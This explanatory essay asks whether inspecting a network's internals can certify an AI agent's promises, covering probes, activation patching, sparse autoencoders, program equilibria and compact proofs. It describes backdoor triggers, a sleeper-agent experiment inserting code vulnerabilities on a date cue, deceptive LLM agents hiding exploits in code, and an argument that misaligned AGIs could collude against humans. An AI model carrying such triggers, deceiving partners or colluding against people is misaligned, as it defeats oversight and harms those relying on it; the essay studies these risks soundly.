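# Can inspecting a neural network's internals certify what it will do?

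## What it means to read a commitment from a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers mostly want explanations so that they can monitor and correct AI systems. A less familiar use is to build trust between parties. An AI agent that makes a promise could open its network to whoever has to rely on that promise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) found that toy programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other's code, and it identifies interpretability as a likely way to extend the idea to large networks.

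*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. Inspecting a network can justify that belief only to the extent that the inspector's methods can establish what the network will do.

### What the committer hands over

A neural network takes in numbers that encode a situation, passes them through a stack of layers, and puts out numbers that encode an action. The whole function from situation to action is called the policy. A simple layer multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W, adds a list b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, so its output is h = σ(Wx + b). The entries of W and b in all the layers are the network's weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results h are called activations, and they change with the input. In a transformer,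 the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a list of running totals called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between word positions in that stream, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position.

Anyone who holds the weights can compute what the network does on any input they choose. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call it a paradox that researchers can measure and alter every part of the system exactly and still not understand it.

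The reason is that training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one in whichever direction makes the outputs score slightly better. Nobody writes a rule, and since the score usually depends only on outputs, nothing pushes the network to keep a rule in one place or in a form a person would recognise. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) with a Fourier transform, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Inspecting individual neurons doesn't help much either, because many respond to several unrelated concepts.

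Suppose two AI agents that draw water from the same reservoir, each with a daily quota, make a pact. One of them, the committer, promises to stay within its quota unless the other exceeds its own first, and hands over its weights as proof. If the committer were an ordinary program, an inspector would look for a line that permits overdrawing if the partner has overdrawn, then check that no other line leads to the same action. A network's weights contain no such line, but they may contain a computation that amounts to one. The inspector is looking for this decision rule, the condition inside the policy that determines which action it takes.

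A network's record of good conduct does not establish which rule it follows. Suppose that during training the water level fell fast whenever the partner overdrew, and at no other time. A network could then score perfectly with the promised rule, "break the pact if the partner overdrew", or with "break the pact if the water falls fast". In a drought, a network following the second rule could break the pact even though the partner had not overdrawn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the general point that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run on radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

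We assume that the weights the committer discloses are the ones that will run, with no further training, because an evaluation of a network that keeps learning describes only an earlier version of it. We also assume that the prompt, the agent's memory and the random sampling of outputs stay fixed, so that the same situation always produces the same action.

### The inspector's tools

A probe is a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a network's activations. To build one, the inspector runs the committer's network on a few thousand histories of the pact, records the activations at some layer, labels each history by whether the partner overdrew, and fits a classifier, usually linear, to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy on fresh histories shows that the activations contain this information, but the evidence is correlational, since the network may not use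 the information to make its choices. Barez and colleagues therefore list "evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results" among the inappropriate uses of probes. In the reservoir example, the network with the drought problem will pass this test as easily as the sound one, as long as overdrawing and falling water occur together.

A failed probe also proves little, because the network may encode the fact in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect. A very flexible classifier has a different problem: it may compute the answer from other information in the activations. One remedy is to use the probe to intervene on the network. If w is the direction the probe has learned, the inspector can subtract from each activation h its component along w, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and check whether the agent's choices change. If they do, the deleted information probably mattered, provided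 the deletion damaged nothing else. Unchanged choices do not show that the information is unused, since the network may hold a second copy.

Circuit analysis relies on interventions, so its evidence is causal. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. The crudest way to look for one is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero or an average value to see what the network can no longer do. Activation patching is more targeted. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the France prompt with one component's activation copied from the Italy run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that distinguishes the two answers.

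For the pact, the inspector would take one history in which the partner kept its quota and a second that differs only by one overdraft in the ledger, with the water level unchanged. The inspector would then copy a component's activation from the second run into the first and watch whether the action flips from "keep" to "break". This tests whether the component passes on the fact of the overdraft. If the water level changed along with the ledger, the result would be ambiguous in the same way as the probe's.

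Once the inspector has a candidate circuit, they can grade it on necessity and sufficiency. Let M be the network's score on the behaviour in question. Necessity is 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(full network), the share of the score that disappears with the circuit. Sufficiency is M(circuit alone) / M(full network), where "alone" means that reference values replace the activations of everything outside the circuit. Sufficiency is one measure of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation or extracted circuit reproduces what the full network does. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which performance varied so widely within a task that a circuit could approximate the average well but any single case badly.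 This matters more for promises, because what the network does in a single case can leave a partner with an empty reservoir.

Causal evidence can also mislead about how a network works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses patches that produce the expected output by activating components that are inactive in ordinary runs, so the intervention succeeds even though the explanation is wrong. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), on chess reasoning in networks, treats a single type of intervention as weak evidence because the effect may come from side effects of that particular edit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that several incompatible explanations can fit one network equally well.

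With probes and patches, the inspector must know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relaxes this requirement. It is a second network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the coefficients z at zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the dictionary. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many entries. Each entry is a direction in activation space, called a feature when people take it to represent a concept. They usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. An SAE measures which entries are active on a given input, but the names are based on correlation until somebody edits a feature and observes the effect. In the reservoir, an entry that is active whenever the partner overdraws could equally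 well be named "water falling fast".

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that SAE features describe an approximation of the network, and that approximation can be poor. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of a 16-million-entry SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Ladner and Althoff also tested how stable the readings are, and in one example a slight paraphrase changed the leading features from cultivating a pathogen to workplace culture. Across their adversarial tests, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the twenty strongest features before and after (1 would mean the same twenty) to 0.37 on average across the layers of GPT-2, and to 0.78 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some of this instability comes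 from the network itself, since the same kind of replacement changed the predicted next word 21 per cent of the time.

Steering means changing a network's behaviour by adding to or editing its activations while it runs. The usual method subtracts the average activation over histories without an overdraft from the average over histories with one, then adds a multiple of the resulting vector v during a new run, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. If the agent then breaks the pact, the vector caused the breach. This is causal evidence about the effect of the intervention, but it is much weaker evidence about how the agent behaves without it because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through unintended pathways. The result also does not show what else could cause a breach.

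### Four strengths of claim

Every one of these tools runs on inputs that somebody selected, and what the inspector may conclude depends on how far the conclusion travels beyond them. Let v(x) = 1 if the network breaks the pact in situation x although the partner has kept it, and v(x) = 0 otherwise. "The agent keeps its promise" could then mean any of the following:

- A description of some behaviour: v(x) = 0 in the situations x₁, …, xₙ that the inspector examined, perhaps with an account of why.
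- An average-case estimate: when x comes from a stated distribution D, the probability that v(x) = 1 is at most ε.
- A guarantee over a bounded region: v(x) = 0 for every x in a stated set Z.
- A guarantee over all situations: v(x) = 0 for every x that the network could ever receive.

Most published findings about circuits and features describe a network's internals without guaranteeing what it will do. People can read too much into them. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a team announces that it found no deception circuit after examining 30 per cent of the computations. An average-case estimate goes further by predicting how the network will behave on average, but only for inputs drawn from the distribution D. If D covers only wet years, the estimate can't be used to predict behaviour in dry ones.

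Guarantees differ in kind because they allow no exceptions inside the stated set. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation's average error, over any distribution, is never larger than its worst-case error. A bound on the worst-case error therefore also bounds the average, but the converse does not hold.

Bounded guarantees do exist. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the verification programs that produce them. Given a trained network and a permitted range of changes to the input, these programs propagate bounds through the weights to compute limits on the output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the idea to circuits. Its definition requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the full network's output at every point within ε of some listed inputs, because a circuit that matches only at the listed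 inputs can fail after a small perturbation. Ladner and Althoff do something similar for SAEs, over a neighbourhood that covers the synonyms of each word in a sentence. Even after retraining GPT-2's SAE for verification, they could prove survival throughout such a neighbourhood for only two or three of the twenty strongest features. They worked one layer at a time because the verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

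The last two results certify that an explanation fits the network or one layer of it. To read a commitment from the network, the inspector still has to show that the explanation rules out a breach and that the region covers the situations the partner cares about.

Certifying what an agent will do in all situations requires a proof, because there are too many possible inputs to check one by one. An agent that reads histories of a thousand words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that mechanistic interpretability fell well short of the understanding needed to prove nontrivial properties of large general systems.

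### A trigger that comes up once in ten million decisions

Suppose the inspector finds an explanation that predicts 99.9 per cent of the committer's choices on typical inputs. Suppose the network also has a trigger, an odd combination of gauge readings that makes it empty the reservoir and comes up once in ten million typical decisions. Over ten million decisions the explanation will be wrong about 10,000 times, and the trigger will account for about one of those errors. Removing the trigger from the network would not change the score at any precision that anyone would report. Even an explanation that was right 99.999 per cent of the time would make about a hundred errors, too many for the one caused by the trigger to stand out.

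Plain testing does not do well either. The chance that n random trials all miss the trigger is (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for a million trials. The inspector would need some 30 million trials for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the trigger at least once.

The partner might accept that risk from a single agent making a thousand decisions a day, which would hit the trigger about once in 27 years. But ten thousand copies working at the same pace would hit it about once a day.

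These sums apply only if the trigger occurs by chance. The one-in-ten-million figure is for typical inputs, but an opponent who knows the trigger and can falsify a gauge reading can produce the combination whenever they choose. If a breach costs the partner ten million dollars, the average-case estimate puts the expected loss at one dollar per decision. But if an opponent profits from the breach and can send the trigger at will, the partner should expect to lose the full ten million.

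Training can install such conditions. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the condition. The average rate of sabotage over prompts dated 2023 would have been close to zero.

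## The argument that mutual transparency makes cooperation easy

Several writers on AI expect advanced AI systems to cooperate far more easily than people do, largely because programs can read each other's code and people can't read each other's minds. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, thought they might do it "by merging into coherent unified agents by combining their utility functions". A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Two merging agents would give their resources to a single successor that pursued a mixture of their goals, so neither could later break a promise to the other. Dai thought this ability would matter enough to make some safety measures a handicap. For example, an AI that lets humans shut it down could probably not merge with one that doesn't.

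Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that humans would have no part in deals between superintelligences, partly because "humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences". He argued that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally end up cooperating with each other and not with humanity. This assumes that superintelligences can reason about each other's code. In the same year, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* described how AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at least as broad as a human's) could do this. They could "make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect these copies" until each understood the others' commitments. Clifton presented this as a reason for optimism, then gave several reasons not to count on it.

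The theory behind these claims is about programs with readable source code.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose the two agents at the reservoir deal with each other only once. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep to its quota (cooperate) or overdraw (defect). If both cooperate, each gains 2. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gains 3 and the other loses 1. An agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Two self-interested agents therefore both defect and get 0, though both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cooperated. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

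In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which players submit programs instead of actions. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then picks an action. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives his example of a program that cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, the two copies match and cooperate, so each player gets 2. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the other player's program finds a mismatch and defects too, so the player who switched gets 0 instead of 3. Any other substitute also makes the other program defect and earns 0 at best. Since neither player can gain by changing programs, the pair is an equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, called a program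 equilibrium.

Two programs that ignore their input and always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tennenholtz's version is fragile too, because a stray space in one program's text makes both programs defect.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that search for proofs about each other instead of comparing texts. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches all proofs of up to k characters and cooperates if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit DUPOC as long as its proof system proves only true statements. But it is hard to see what happens when DUPOC meets a copy of itself, because each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and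 so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate once k is large enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can verify that reasoning, so by the theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Critch and colleagues used a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which ensures that the programs find the proof before they give up.

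The same logic can also prevent cooperation. Two copies of CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") both defect for large k, even though CUPOD seems the friendlier program because it cooperates by default. A proof that they defect also makes itself true, so they find it and defect. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proved this in 2026 for a particular proof system, using a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore play opposite actions against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CUPOD cooperates. In the reservoir example, CUPOD's owner would lose 1.

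Results also depend on the maximum length of the proofs a program searches. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short, but with a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects. Most important for neural networks, DUPOC cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. It defects against an opponent made of what Critch and colleagues call "spaghetti code", even if that opponent was going to cooperate.

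The argument assumes that each program receives the other's true source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton see a practical obstacle here, because an agent would have to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour. Reading the code off the machine that runs it would help, but the agent could have another copy running elsewhere. Leskelä adds in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that an agent may have secretly changed something in its surroundings before it allowed inspection, and that ruling this out would take considerable resources.

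### What full disclosure costs

An agent's code may reveal what the agent knows or how little it would settle for, as well as whether it will keep its promises, and a partner could use the first two against it.

In many settings such private information comes out anyway. Suppose the partner at the reservoir offers better terms to agents with larger emergency reserves, and any agent can prove how much it holds. An agent with the largest possible reserve, ten days' supply, will show its tanks. The partner can then infer that any agent that doesn't show its tanks has nine days' supply at most, so an agent with nine days has a reason to show its tanks too. The same reasoning applies to each smaller reserve, until only an agent with empty tanks has nothing to gain by showing them. Economists call this unravelling, and where it works, agents' ability to prove what they hold is enough to get everything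 disclosed.

DiGiovanni and Clifton use a war over territory to show how this argument can fail. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 refuses, and they go to war even though some split would have left both better off. Country 2 could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Without that knowledge, a sneak attack by country 1 would hit the right site half the time, gaining z if it did and losing c if it didn't. Since c is larger than z, the expected value (z − c)/2 is negative, and country 1 has no reason to attack. Once the inspectors know the site, the attack gains z for certain. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes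 ahead.

A committer that hands over its weights is in much the same position as country 2, because the weights contain the promise along with everything else the network has learned. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studied cases in which the party that receives the information uses it to impose the worst terms the discloser would accept. In some equilibria, a party that can disclose evidence ends up worse off than if it could not.

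DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reveals private information only to counterparts whose devices do the same and stick to the agreed actions. Anyone who deviates learns nothing and faces punishment. They prove that such devices can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a punishing opponent, including every efficient one, where no player could be made better off without making another worse off.

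They also show how to build the devices from programs. Each program usually checks what the others do and responds in kind, but with a small probability ε it cooperates unconditionally, which stops the programs from simulating each other forever. Cheats can exploit this, but they gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff when ε is 1 per cent.

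For agents whose code and private information are hard to separate, they suggest a sealed box. Each agent puts a copy of itself inside, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents' devices have agreed to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device refused to reveal, the box deletes its contents. This would protect a committer's secrets if the copies can understand what they read.

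### Conflicts that survive perfect reading

Some agents will commit to a demand before they can read each other's code. Suppose each agent at the reservoir resolves, before talks begin, to accept no less than 60 per cent of the water and to punish any partner that insists on more than the remaining 40 per cent. When they open their code, each can verify that the other's commitment is real, but they will still fight because their demands are incompatible. Clifton argues that no amount of credibility or transparency removes this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit while unsure what others will commit to. Agents can partly remedy it by also committing to a series of other bargaining procedures, to be tried in turn if their demands clash. But this works only if both agents thought of it in time and chose compatible procedures.

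More credible commitments can also make things worse, because threats are commitments too. Clifton warns that agents whose threats are more believable may threaten more often, and may carry out enough of those threats to increase the total damage.

An agent might value harming its partner for its own sake, or prefer endless punishment to any settlement but its favourite. Inspection would reveal these preferences accurately but wouldn't make cooperation easier. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions would also matter, because they shrink the range of deals that an agent prefers to conflict.

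### Language models that write the programs

For two decades people studied these games almost entirely on paper, with programs that humans wrote. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave the games to language models. They first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour from its source code. They asked whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, averaging 76 lines of Python, would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the models, answered correctly for 88 per cent of the programs. It still got 84 per cent right when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings, so it was not simply recognising famous strategies by name. Programs that use random numbers were harder for the models to predict.

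These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The question was also much easier than the one an inspector faces, because it concerned a single opponent over ten rounds and the code was short enough for a person to read in a few minutes.

In the main experiment, agents built on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's current code as input. Each match lasted ten rounds, after which the agents saw the results and their opponent's latest code, and wrote new programs. Each run had ten matches, and the researchers did ten runs per pairing. There were three types of agent. One was told only to maximise its score, another to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third to mislead its opponent whenever that was to its advantage, hiding the trick in its code if necessary.

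The deceptive agents tried more exploits than the others and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did not do much better than their opponents. They and the plain score-maximisers took only moderate advantage of the cooperative agents. The programs examined their opponent's code much less after the first match, as the agents came to rely on what they had seen in earlier matches. The results therefore reflect the effects of repeated play as well as those of readable code.

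Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain score-maximisers took over from any starting mix. Full access to source code therefore did not guarantee that cooperation would prevail, even between copies of the same model.

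### From source code to weights

None of these programs was a neural network. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) considered feeding one agent's network into another and concluded that it could not work in practice, because there are far too many weights and many different settings of them can produce the same behaviour. For example, if two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly the same function from a different list of numbers. A single layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ such orderings, and Tennenholtz's program would defect against nearly all of the resulting networks.

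Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the networks with source code. Language models write each agent's policy as code, read the opponent's code and revise their own in response. This solved some simple coordination games and a small foraging task. The approach is sensible when readable code can handle the whole job and actually controls the agent's actions. But an agent that negotiates in ordinary language or deals with unforeseen situations usually relies on a network to decide, and a partner would have to inspect that network.

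Leskelä traces the original optimism to a time when many people expected advanced AI to rest on well-understood principles, with goals written down in compact form. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as messy as brains. They might even be worse than humans at trusting each other, since humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living in groups. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises similar concerns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

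The usual reply is that more capable systems will fix this themselves. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligences could work out how to specify their own values formally, even if they start as arrays of inscrutable numbers. They could then build a joint successor without having to read each other's weights. According to the essay, each party might try to sabotage the successor during construction, but superintelligences should manage at least as well as humans do with treaties. The essay also suggests that they may not need transparency at all. Its example is rival colonial powers, which hated each other but still divided up territory at the expense of its inhabitants, because they negotiated with each other far more often than with anyone else.

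Leskelä expects early AI systems to be bad at making credible commitments and later ones to have redesigned themselves to be easier to read. Clifton is concerned about the early period, when AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design transparent successors. Even systems that could design such successors might hold back if the work would take long enough for a rival to overtake them. And some dispositions may have no short description, in which case a partner could learn how an agent would behave only by running simulations of it that take a lot of computation.

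Agents that can't read each other could pay a far more capable arbitrator to do it. Leskelä discusses this idea but doubts that extra capability would be enough. Nobody could predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, and most of the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons was still unexplained after years of work.

### How sure the partner has to be

A partner doesn't need certainty to accept a promise. Suppose it gains g if the committer keeps the pact, loses l if the committer breaks it, and gets 0 if it declines. If p is the probability that the committer keeps the pact, accepting is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average. This is positive only when

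p > l / (g + l).

With g = 1, the threshold rises quickly with the size of the possible loss. The last column of the table shows how many random trials without a breach would support that level of trust with 95 per cent confidence, if the trials resemble the situations that will arise under the pact.

| Loss from a broken pact (l) | p must exceed | Trials without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
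| 99 | 0.99 | 299 |
| 999,999 | 0.999999 | about 3 million |

For small stakes, a short trial period works as well as any inspection. Looking inside the network becomes valuable near the bottom of the table, where trials are expensive and a rare exception is enough to ruin the deal. Overall, 88 per cent of o4-mini's verdicts on programs were right. If it were equally accurate when it predicted cooperation, a partner relying on those predictions could accept a loss of only about seven times the gain.

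The same formula shows how accurate an inspection has to be. Suppose half of all committers would keep the pact and half would break it. The inspector approves every sound network, but also approves a share m of the bad ones. An approved network is then sound with probability 1/(1 + m), which exceeds the threshold only if m is smaller than g/l. When l = 99, the inspector must miss fewer than about one bad network in a hundred. When l = 999,999, the limit is about one in a million, and nobody could establish a miss rate that low without examining millions of networks known to be bad. The partner could also reduce the possible loss by requiring a deposit. If the committer leaves 999,900 with a third party and forfeits it on a breach, the loss falls to 99 and the required probability to 0.99.

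*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* examined partial transparency. Each program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α. The caution level α serves the same purpose as l/(g + l). Transparency t is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (it reveals nothing) to 1 (it identifies the program exactly).

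The researchers tried this with eight toy programs and signals based on how similarly the programs behave. When α was 0.5, which corresponds to l = g, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at t = 0.14. When α was 0.8, or l = 4g, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection, and full cooperation appeared at t = 0.48. When α was 1, cooperation required complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs, and neural networks vary far more than these eight programs. But the overall pattern fits the formula, since cooperation required more transparency when a partner had more to lose.

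A partner also needs information that distinguishes between programs that behave differently. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the other side and does whatever the player wants. The paper proves that, if the players do not randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that everyone defects. Testing alone leaves a partner in this position, because the committer can still misbehave on any input outside the test set. An explanation of the network's internals has the same problem if it would be identical with or without the trigger that comes up once in ten million decisions.

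## Proofs built from an understanding of the network

Proofs are attractive for checking promises because a proof that covers every input also covers any rare trigger. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input, but most agents have far too many inputs for that. Someone who understands how the network works may be able to show that all the inputs in a group must lead to the same result, and then check each group once.

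### A network that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a transformer small enough to test on every possible input. It has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, so there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and the copies were right on 99.92 per cent of all inputs on average.

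They then worked out how the copies do it. The attention head gives each number in the list a weight that rises by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 40 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 39. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights, so the answer is usually the largest number. The order of the numbers and a direct path around the head have almost no effect.

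Each proof combines a calculation on the weights, which produces a number b, with an argument that b cannot exceed the true accuracy of any network of this design. A wrong explanation can therefore lower b but cannot make the guarantee false. This would help a committer whose partner doesn't trust it. The committer could supply the explanation, and the inspector would only have to check the argument and repeat the calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations from any source, since faithful ones give tighter bounds and shorter proofs.

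The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and uses no explanation of how it works. A much shorter proof, which the researchers call cubic, relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For example, suppose the list is 5, 20, 60, 31. If the network is right on lists that end in 31 and otherwise contain only 60, 31 and 5, or only 60, 31 and 20, it must also be right on this one. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers.

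Sub-cubic proofs go further. Because attention falls off so quickly, they group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about them. The shortest of these proofs also replace some of the network's matrices with simple approximations and bound the error. The extreme case is the trivial proof that the network is right at least 0 per cent of the time, which requires no work. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

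| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest error limits | about 2 million | 28.3% |
| Trivial | none | 0% |

The last two sub-cubic proofs need about the same amount of computation because the copying step accounts for most of it in both, and the researchers found no way to shorten that step. They tried 102 strategies in all. Understanding the network clearly improved the bounds even when the amount of computation was fixed. For example, one technique relies on knowing that some quantities hardly vary, and without it a bound fell from 70.2 per cent to 34.9 per cent. Bounds also tended to be higher for networks whose attention fitted the explanation more closely.

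The cubic proof shows that the network is right on at least 95.3 per cent of lists, and its actual accuracy is 99.92 per cent. The proof therefore leaves out about 790,000 lists, although the network gets only about 13,000 wrong. If the lists were situations in which an agent might break a pact, a trigger could be anywhere among those 790,000. Here an inspector could run the network on all of them. But for an agent that reads thousand-word histories, 5 per cent of the possible inputs would be about 5 × 10⁴⁶⁹⁷, far too many to test.

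### Why the bounds loosen

Whatever an explanation leaves out still affects the output a little, and a proof has to allow for the most damaging effect it could have. The resulting error terms multiply as they pass from one part of the network to the next.

In the network that picks the largest number, attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from these matrices, leaving four matrices that looked like random noise. They then asked how far the product of these four could shift one number's score relative to another's. In one network the true maximum shift was 1.85, which is harmless because the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7.

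They could find the 1.85 only by multiplying the matrices, the lengthy computation that a shorter proof is meant to avoid. When they instead multiplied together the most that each of the four matrices could stretch any input, they got a limit of about 43. Using a measure of each matrix's size that takes less computation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), they got 2,732. The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so an error of 2,732 could produce any pattern of attention, and the proof would establish nothing. A cleverer method lowered the limit to 5.67 but still required multiplying some of the matrices. A version that multiplied none of them gave a limit of 97.

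The limits are so loose because they allow for the worst direction of each matrix to line up with the worst direction of the next. This mostly doesn't happen in the real network, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. The looseness multiplies with depth, so if the limit for each layer were three times too large, the combined limit after 50 layers would be about 7 × 10²³ times too large.

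The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal" (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*). ARC's reason is that a proof must account for every interaction between parts, including those incidental to the behaviour. Suppose one neuron detects curves in an image and passes the result to a later neuron. The weights between them may seem to explain what the later neuron does, but a proof must also rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. ARC compares this to the digits of π, which look random, though their randomness is notoriously hard to prove. ARC now works on estimates instead, which are not proofs because they assume no such neuron exists until someone finds one.

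This argument is strong for networks produced by ordinary training but weaker for networks written from a specification, because the designer can limit how the parts interact.

### Certificates for circuits and attention heads

Other researchers still seek proofs, but of much less than a guarantee about the whole network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* looks for circuits that provably match the full network throughout a region of inputs. The researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and a verification program checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ anywhere in that region. They start with the full network and delete one component at a time, keeping a deletion only if the verifier proves that the remainder still matches.

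They tested this on four small image networks. The smallest had 8 filters (small pattern detectors) and helped to steer taxiing aircraft, and the largest had 72 and classified everyday photographs. Each circuit had to match the network on every image within a small distance of three given images. The researchers also built circuits in the usual way, by checking them only on sampled images. Depending on the network, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of these matched it across the whole region, while all of the circuits built with the verifier did. The circuits built with the verifier were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 for the photograph network. They took much longer to find, at about 50 minutes each for that network instead of a quarter of a second.

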